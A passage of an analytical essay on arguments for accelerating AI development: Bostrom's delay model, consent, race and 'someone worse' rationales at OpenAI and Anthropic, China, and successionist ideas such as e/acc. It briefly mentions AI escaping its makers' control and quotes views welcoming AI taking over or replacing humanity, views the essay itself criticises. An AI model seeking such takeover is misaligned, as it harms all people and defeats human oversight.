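His second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which research lowers it. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and *m*₁ the chance afterwards. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

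*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if this number is negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ to 1/40 and *m*₁ to 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, the expression in square brackets is about 1.07, and the best wait is eight months. Other starting points give the following waits.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
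|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research achieves nothing, people die while they wait and gain no safety. If research reduces the risk very quickly, they don't need to wait long.

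The model overstates how many lives a short wait would lose. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate of about 0.75% in his formula, the best wait in the example rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is probably too long, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but the best wait is more likely to be several years than several months.

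The eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years when Bostrom assumes that people care 3% less about each successive year. If he also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, the wait drops to zero. If people also value extra years less the more of them they already have, the wait is just over a year, and the launch would still have a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after the system is finished, 25% a year for another year, and 5% a year or less from then on. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly but wait before releasing it fully.

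Bostrom's advice to build AI quickly and then slow down before deploying it gives a developer who fears AI a reason to hurry, but the second half is much harder to follow. He writes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and that a pause by one company lasts only until a competitor catches up. A company that built AI quickly and then had four months to pause would have given up slower, earlier safety research for much less than he promises.

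Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong. The most serious in his model is that a temporary ban might become permanent. People would then live for 40 more years instead of 1,400, which the model treats as nearly as bad as dying at once. So if a pause cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it would achieve almost nothing. This is a strong reply to people who want a long pause, but it assumes that AI would make lives extremely long. If AI added only 20 years, a permanent ban would be a much smaller loss.

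Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, nonetheless introduced it in his newsletter with the words "so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). The argument has therefore reached people who build AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had predicted in the discussion of the paper that people would use its calculations as vague support for going faster.

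### What changes if future people count

Bostrom's most famous argument about delay puts reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that humanity loses at least ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling nearby galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1% of the available time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On that basis, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 points if only existing people count.

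The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, since people alive now can benefit from new technology only if it arrives before they die. He develops that case in the 2026 paper, and he told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics.

Counting future people doesn't always favour a long wait, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the danger of AI and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks.

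Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the person-affecting view was a strange basis for decisions about everyone's future. He argued that if any earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another commenter defended the view as close to how people behave, citing falling birth rates and politicians who argue mostly about the living. Habryka answered that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified by the end of humanity even if everyone now alive died happy.

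Most people probably care somewhat about future generations, and even a little concern makes the best wait much longer in Bostrom's model. A third commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

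Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, turns the criticism round. Campaigners for a pause have often told him that it could be worthwhile even if billions of people died early because they missed out on better medicine. He concludes that these campaigners care less about the people who are alive than about people who may never exist. Barnett thinks human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, but he denies that even the smallest reduction in its probability justifies any cost to the living. (He also believes that AI could carry on a valuable civilisation without us, which makes extinction less bad in his eyes than in theirs.)

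Barnett's criticism is fair to make of anyone who would accept decades of delay for a tiny gain in safety. But at 62 million deaths a year, a pause would have to last 32 years before two billion people died, and it would be responsible for all of those deaths only if AI could have prevented every one. His argument has much less force against a delay of a year or two. Even people who care only about those alive today should want a delay that short if it cuts the risk by several percentage points.

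### Whether the cures need superintelligence, and how soon patients would get them

Narrower AI might save many of the same lives. A system that designs drugs or finds tumours on scans doesn't need to be able to run a company or break into computer networks, so people could slow down general AI while still improving these tools. One commenter on Bostrom's paper called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy. If narrower tools would prevent half of all deaths anyway, delaying superintelligence would lead to half as many additional deaths as it would without those tools.

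Bostrom accepts the principle. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he writes, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would do no more harm than waiting less than ten years does now. But he notes that progress in longevity research has been slow so far. Another commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the best launch date depends heavily on it. Nobody knows how much narrow tools can achieve, either. Automating most of a biology laboratory's work may require a system that can plan, write software and run experiments by itself, and such a system would be hard to keep narrow.

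Even a very capable AI would take time to save lives, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach patients around the world. Bostrom gives this reason for doubting that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, yet in his model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence launches.

Delaying AI can do just as much harm when drug trials are slow. If every new drug needs ten years of testing, an AI that arrives a year later still produces each cure a year later. Delay does less harm only if people can work on the bottleneck while they wait for the AI. For example, if hospitals in poor countries will not be able to deliver a treatment until 2040, it makes little difference to their patients whether AI discovers it in 2028 or 2029.

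The benefits might also go to very few people. A commenter imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires get to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and no sensible person would accept any noticeable risk of extinction for that. The case is extreme, since many medicines become cheap once their patents expire, but it shows that the argument for speed holds only if AI works and its benefits reach ordinary patients.

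### Asking the people who bear the risk

Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence the way Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates this with a taxi ride. You are in the back with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you say no. Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people at risk before releasing a new model, and Häggström thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint because nobody knew the probability of disaster and billions of lives were at stake.

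Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, however, while the case for AI rests on saving lives. A closer comparison would be an ambulance carrying healthy passengers and a patient who will die unless the driver jumps the gap. This driver has a serious reason to jump, but it is still far from obvious that he may risk the others' lives without asking them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks Bostrom for saying "not a word about consent" and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. It is difficult to say what asking for consent would involve. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse, but Häggström concedes that no large project would ever go ahead if every person on Earth could veto a technology. He wants democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the risk.

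Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by comparing the decision to surgery. The patient makes the final choice, he wrote, but someone else can still analyse the risks to help him, and an analysis of AI's risks is likewise useful whoever ought to decide. This is a good defence of the paper, but it doesn't justify a company that cites the paper's conclusions and goes ahead with AI development without asking anyone.

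A vote on when to launch would not remove the conflict between different people's interests. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. A majority that voted for delay would decide for a minority who would not live to see the benefits and had not agreed to wait for them. But doctors may not risk a healthy person's life without permission, even to save a dying one, and it is hard to see why AI developers should be allowed to.

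The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because small risks add up. If every release had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

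## The belief that someone worse would build it first

Some people build or fund AI because they expect it to arrive whatever they do, and would rather it came from them than from someone reckless or hostile. They can believe this while wishing that nobody would build it at all, so the reasoning appeals especially to people who fear AI. Founders, politicians and donors have all used a version of it:

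1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not we take part.
2. Who builds it makes a large difference to what happens.
3. We would handle it better than whoever would otherwise be in front.
4. So we should build it, or fund the people who will.

The conclusion also depends on how a company's entry affects other developers. Suppose that a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company only 10%. If the careful company enters and has a 30% chance of finishing first, it lowers the overall risk by 3 percentage points. But its entry may create a race dynamic, in which each developer becomes less cautious because it fears that a rival will finish first. If the hurry adds more than 3 points to the overall risk, the careful company has made the world more dangerous. The company may also underestimate its own risk. If that risk is really 18%, entering lowers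 the overall risk by only 0.6 points, and a little extra hurry is enough to cancel the benefit.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to ensure the technology belonged to the world. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public in Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

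Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Musk was afraid of DeepMind and of its head, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that the laboratory was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he explained that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

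Musk gave a more colourful account in court in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's founding to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him "specieist", meaning unfairly biased towards his own species. The emails confirm that he feared Google at the time, and they are better evidence than his testimony, which he gave while suing OpenAI.

The fear also helped OpenAI recruit. On the day of the launch, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers, and that the new staff were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He still proposed raising everyone's pay by at least $100,000. The founding researchers ended up with salaries of $275,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. At least one of them seems to have given up a lot of money to join, since Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered him about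 $1.25 million a year.

It is less clear why OpenAI would have been safer than Google. Its founders said publicly that they would spread AI widely, so that many people with similar systems could keep any one bad actor in check. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving the technology away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. But he said it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI got closer, and Musk agreed.

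Less than a month after the launch, the founders privately expected to give up the openness that most visibly set them apart from Google. They still planned to share the benefits of AI widely, but everyone else would have to trust them to do it. Altman's first plan for governing the project had the same weakness, because five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what was good for the world whenever that was not obvious.

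### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's staff decided that its leaders were the wrong people to build powerful AI. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic.

Amodei's explanation for leaving OpenAI has become harsher over the years. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he describes a group of colleagues who trusted one another and held two beliefs more strongly than most people at the company. They thought that models would keep improving almost without limit with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so somebody also had to work on alignment.

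By June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was explaining his departure from OpenAI mainly by its leaders' character. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he says that he disagreed with them about safety, but that such disagreements are not enough to make someone leave. He says he left because he thought they were dishonest and were "not in it for the reasons they say". The Decoder reports that he has also said that someone who works for an insincere leader ends up contributing to "something bad".

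The two accounts are compatible, since people who trust one another may leave together because they distrust someone else. But both come from Amodei, who now competes with OpenAI and may have had other grievances. The Decoder also summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, who found that Amodei repeatedly felt OpenAI had denied him recognition and left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

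The change of emphasis matters because the two complaints have different remedies. Someone could have responded to a flawed safety plan by publishing a better one or arguing for it from inside OpenAI. But if OpenAI's leaders were untrustworthy, no plan would have been enough, and other people needed to be at the frontier.

### The race to the top

Amodei does not claim that Anthropic has to finish first. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei sets out a theory he calls the race to the top, in which a careful, successful company pushes its rivals to adopt its safety practices. He gives three ways in which this can happen:

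- Anthropic publishes its technical safety methods, and other companies use them.
- Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices in order to hire.
- It publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public to oversee the whole industry.

His main example is recruiting. Many of the people Anthropic hires chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

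The mechanism is plausible, because a company that is losing researchers has a strong reason to find out why. It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that are easy to adopt. A rival can publish a safety policy within weeks without delaying any models, but it would be much more reluctant to hold back its best product for a year, since it might lose more customers than it gained researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but sees a risk that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whichever practice they think it wants to hear about. Other companies may then overestimate how much researchers care about that practice.

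Amodei admits a conflict in the theory. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is ahead of them, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly over six years and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety. He does not think the second justifies the first, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

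This concession matters because a company can reduce risk without being first. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the careful company never finishes first but its influence cuts the rival's risk from 20% to 18%. The overall risk still falls by 2 percentage points. If leading would have cut the rival's risk by one more point, it would reduce the overall risk further only if the hurry it caused added less than a point. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic certainly needs to be good enough to attract researchers and customers, but its theory gives much weaker support for being first.

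There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced the industry. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. A White House accord on superintelligence later advocated similar steps for other developers. Anthropic's contribution is hard to measure, because a growing number of alarming incidents had also put pressure on everyone.

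### Democracies and China

The same argument applies to countries, with China in place of Google. Amodei makes a strong case for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state with 100 million such geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and designing weapons. An opponent three years behind might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

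He also worries about how dictators would use AI on their own people. A government could analyse everyone's data to infer their private thoughts, and a drone army would carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Earlier dictatorships needed the cooperation of many people who could change their minds. A dictatorship that did not need them might last indefinitely, so a temporary lead in AI could have permanent consequences.

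Amodei therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. The members would defend one another and would have to renounce AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

Others in industry and government also cite competition with China. OpenAI (2024) called it "critical" for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, in a post mostly about Musk's lawsuit. Congress is considering bills to tighten export controls on chips and the machines that make them, which Amodei supports. People who share this concern favor different policies. President Trump uses it to oppose a slowdown, while Amodei wants to slow down and also keep chips out of China.

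Amodei's policy is more consistent than it may look, because staying ahead does not always require going faster. If American developers are a year ahead and spend six months on extra safety work, they will still be six months ahead. Denying China chips lengthens the lead without speeding up American AI. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Competition with China is therefore a good argument for keeping the lead, but a much weaker one for building as fast as possible.

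The argument also assumes that whoever builds the AI will control it. This is reasonable if the main danger is that a government will use AI to conquer or oppress people. It is much less reasonable if the main danger is misalignment, because an AI that escaped its makers' control would be no safer if a democracy had built it. For people who mainly fear misalignment, the important question is which country would be more careful, and a country that thinks it is losing a race may not be careful at all.

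Critics also doubt that China would race ahead regardless. Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* includes the argument that the Chinese Communist Party likes control far too much to let a company build something that could overthrow it. Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, said in 2026 that the leading researchers he had met in Beijing and Shenzhen took the prospect of human-level AI less seriously than Americans did. He thought the government could easily restrain its companies once its leaders believed in the danger. His guest, the investor Jaan Tallinn, pointed out that Chinese officials have said they are open to coordination, though he found it hard to know what they intended.

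These are reasons to negotiate, though negotiations may fail. A government that likes control may stop its companies from building superintelligence and then try to build it itself. Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but by the autumn he wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He still cites the danger of authoritarian states getting there first as a reason not to halt development altogether.

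People who say they are in a race can also help create one. In July 2017 Musk sent OpenAI's leaders a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, fully agreed and replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. They already had other reasons for the change, above all the cost of computing.

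A Chinese official could read OpenAI's statement about American leadership, or Amodei's comparison with swordsmen, and draw the same conclusion about the United States. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Amodei's coalition might worsen it, because he wants to put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage, although he also offers them a way to join.

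American rhetoric did not create China's ambitions, however. China announced its plan when OpenAI was little known and had only 55 employees. A fairer criticism is that talk of a race speeds up a competition that already exists and makes each side less willing to believe the other's offers to slow down. Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that the AI race is still happening mostly in the United States. If so, American companies are competing mainly with one another, and competition with China explains less of their hurry than they suggest.

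### Funders who want influence over safety

A donor or investor can also try to put careful people in charge by funding a company in return for a say in how it is run. In the best-documented example, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In return for the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

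Open Philanthropy said it mainly wanted influence, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from anything OpenAI would do with the money. It thought AI might transform the world within 20 years, and that if so, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety research would become more respectable once a leading developer took it seriously.

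Open Philanthropy had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch. OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secret. OpenAI had since published material closer to that view, and by the time of the grant Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions, and saw this as a chance for useful discussion. It also disclosed that Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made Karnofsky a less independent judge of whether OpenAI deserved his trust, though they do not show that the grant was a mistake.

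Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was getting something more valuable than money from Open Philanthropy's grant. If the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for caring about AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His argument about OpenAI's motives is speculative, but a funder that buys a board seat to restrain a company does improve the company's reputation immediately, even if it never manages to restrain it.

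Open Philanthropy intended to judge the grant partly by whether it changed what OpenAI did. There are only hints of this in the public record. In September 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit company, Altman reported that Karnofsky was "irked" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the plan that month, but mainly because its founders had quarrelled with Musk. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, while the grant was still running. In late 2020 the Amodeis left because they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, which suggests that the partnership had not produced the kind of leadership it was meant to encourage. Karnofsky might still have prevented worse decisions without anyone outside the boardroom knowing. He later said that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

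Jaan Tallinn tried to gain influence by investing. He helped build Skype and became convinced in 2009 that AI threatened humanity. He then invested in DeepMind and served as a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He summed up his strategy in an April 2023 interview with Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

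An investor who cares about safety may let a company delay a product that other shareholders would want to sell immediately. But the investors he displaces can put their money into a competitor. Tallinn saw part of this problem from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another developer might intensify the competition.

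By 2023 he thought his plan had failed. He had supported an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and was disappointed when Anthropic and the other developers he had funded did not sign it. (Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions.) He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing such dangerous work.

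Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and recommended someone he trusted from Open Philanthropy instead. He explained in 2026 that joining the board would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. Hsu asked him whether he had played any part in Anthropic's decision that spring to delay the general release of Mythos, a very capable model. He said he had not played a direct part, because each stakeholder has less of a voice as the company grows.

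This is unsurprising given the sums involved. The round that Tallinn led was less than 0.1% of the money Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Early investors' influence shrinks as a company gets richer and has more dangerous decisions to make. Tallinn has since described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. That is a different justification, because it would work even if he had no influence over the companies.

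### Whether the builders are the responsible ones

The weakest part of the argument is each builder's belief that its own judgement is better. According to Tallinn, Hassabis once hoped that DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Musk and Altman did not trust Google with such a lead, so they founded OpenAI. Amodei did not trust Altman, so he founded Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI over who would control it, and started xAI in 2023. Tallinn thinks that Hassabis's strategy stopped working once these companies existed, because people and ideas move between them and nobody stays far ahead for long. Each founder may have had good reasons for distrusting the others, but by starting competing companies they made it much harder for any of them to stop.

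If four companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least three are mistaken. These mistakes matter more than in most industries, because one overconfident group is enough to start a new company. Suppose that ten groups consider entering, that none would improve matters, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one enters is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A group can guard against it by giving weight to the decisions of other well-informed people who considered the same opportunity and declined.

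Builders can also lose sight of their purpose without noticing. The world was supposed to trust OpenAI's founders more than Google. In September 2017 two of them, Sutskever and Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they had nearly accepted terms under which Musk could have become the dictator. To their credit, they admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

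Anthropic has some claim to be more careful than its rivals. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its first chatbot much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. He has called the delay of Mythos the first serious exception to his view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. He owns shares in Anthropic, but he has also criticised it in public, so his opinion deserves some weight. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admits to struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes does not.

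For the race to the top to work, Anthropic only has to be more careful than its competitors and able to influence them. Amodei doesn't have to believe that Anthropic is uniquely safe, and the company told Fortune (2025) that he had "never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". The more modest claim is easier to believe, but it could be true even if every company, including Anthropic, were too reckless.

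When an interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He told Bloomberg that his remedy is for the trustworthy companies to agree on standards that the untrustworthy ones would then find hard to refuse. But Amodei, Altman and Musk would probably disagree about which companies are trustworthy. Outside evaluators could settle some of that disagreement by comparing how the companies handle dangerous results, which is a good reason to give them access.

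Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. An independent trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but Anthropic's seven founders control a majority of the votes. They could each lose billions of dollars by deciding to stop, even after giving away everything they have pledged.

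## The belief that more powerful AI is good in itself, even as humanity's successor

Most people who build or fund AI hope it will benefit human beings, for example by curing diseases, making people richer or keeping them free. A smaller number think more powerful AI would be good even if people gained nothing from it, and some would accept it as humanity's replacement. This smaller group holds at least three different views, though critics often treat its members as alike. Effective accelerationists want intelligence and energy use to grow as fast as possible. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the world as possible, think AI minds could be far happier than human ones. A person can hold all three views at once, but only effective accelerationism is mainly about speed.

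### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 and promotes it on X under the name Based Beff Jezos. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) summarise e/acc's main arguments: that everything good comes from growth, that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, that human wants are infinite, and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without limit. They object that e/acc trusts an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology.

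Someone who strongly favours free markets could accept most of this and still want humanity to survive. The more unusual part of e/acc is its appeal to thermodynamics, the physics of energy and heat. Living things stay ordered by taking in useful energy and giving off heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy may tend to arrange itself so that it absorbs and gives off more, which could help explain how life began. Supporters of e/acc extend this idea to whole civilisations. In a 2022 text quoted in *Unpicking Extinction*, they describe a "thermodynamic bias" towards bigger and smarter civilisations that are better at finding and using energy. They call this the "will of the universe" and want people to embrace it. They do not care what kind of mind uses the energy, and declared "no affinity for biological humans" on their website.

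*Unpicking Extinction* objects that this argument relies heavily on England's theory. We can learn little about which societies will last from a theory of how molecules organise themselves. AI systems might also fight one another and waste the energy they captured, in which case e/acc would fail by its own standard.

Even if the physics were right, it would not show what people should do. A burning forest releases energy much faster than a living one, but that is no reason to start a fire. If the universe is bound to produce smarter civilisations, they will come without our help. Otherwise, people who want to bring them about need a reason other than what nature tends to do.

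A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* defended Verdon by comparing entropy, which rises as useful energy turns into waste heat, to money in Ayn Rand's philosophy. The reader wrote that entropy isn't good in itself, but that a rapid increase is a strong sign that people are on the right track. This is more sensible than valuing entropy for its own sake, but the sign is unreliable, because a forest fire also increases entropy rapidly without achieving anything good. Supporters of e/acc would still have to explain what good thing rising entropy is supposed to indicate.

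The most successful minds might have no conscious experience. The 2022 text dismisses this worry, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Nobody knows whether that is true. If it is false, the fastest-growing civilisation might contain no conscious beings to enjoy it.

Many people who use the e/acc label probably like its enthusiasm for growth and have never thought much about its other ideas. Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", yet he argues against delay on the grounds that it would cause human deaths. Putting "e/acc" in a social media profile therefore does not show that someone would accept human extinction.

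### AI as humanity's heir

The idea that machines could be our descendants is older than e/acc. *Unpicking Extinction* lists the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton among writers who have imagined humanity evolving into something no longer biological. Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, a way of training AI with rewards, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him asking people to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone, and then asking, "is it so bad?" He says that humans succeeded earlier species and that it would be arrogant to think our form should last forever.

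In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks quotes a more cautious remark by Sutton, that humanity's extinction would be OK if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Sutton has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it.

The arguments for AI as humanity's successor are separate. Humans did displace other species, but that does not mean those species should have welcomed it. The claim that humanity would hold the universe back would be a real reason to welcome succession if it were true, but it assumes that the AI would be better than us, which is the point in dispute. If succession is inevitable, resistance may be futile, but nobody has a duty to help. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price sees a version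 of "might makes right" in such doctrines.

Google's co-founder Larry Page is the most powerful person whom others have called a successionist, but the evidence about him is second-hand. The report that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" comes from Musk, who later founded two of Google's competitors and so is not a neutral witness. In the New York Times' account of a conversation between them, which *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, which is different from dying out.

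Sam Altman guessed in a 2017 blog post that humans would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) He thought a merger was probably the best case. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which quotes the post, concludes that he sees human extinction as the best case, but that is true only if people who merge with machines stop being human.

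The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a merger of humans and AI would last. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking go the same way, people who merge with AI will soon fall behind AI with no human part.

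Alexander would accept some successors, such as AIs that explore the galaxy, make art that we could not understand, argue about politics and remember humanity fondly. But he also imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. Even though these aliens are conscious individuals and more advanced than we are, he would want humans to defeat them, and he thinks Page would too. He argues that aliens willing to kill us are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to let AI replace humanity if it did not want to do so by force.

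The researcher Andrew Critch has met people who accept human extinction because they regard AI as humanity's children. This differs from ordinary parenthood, in which most parents hope their children will outlive them but don't expect their children to kill them.

In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes attending an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. But one torch can light another without going out, so the comparison gives no reason to accept human extinction.

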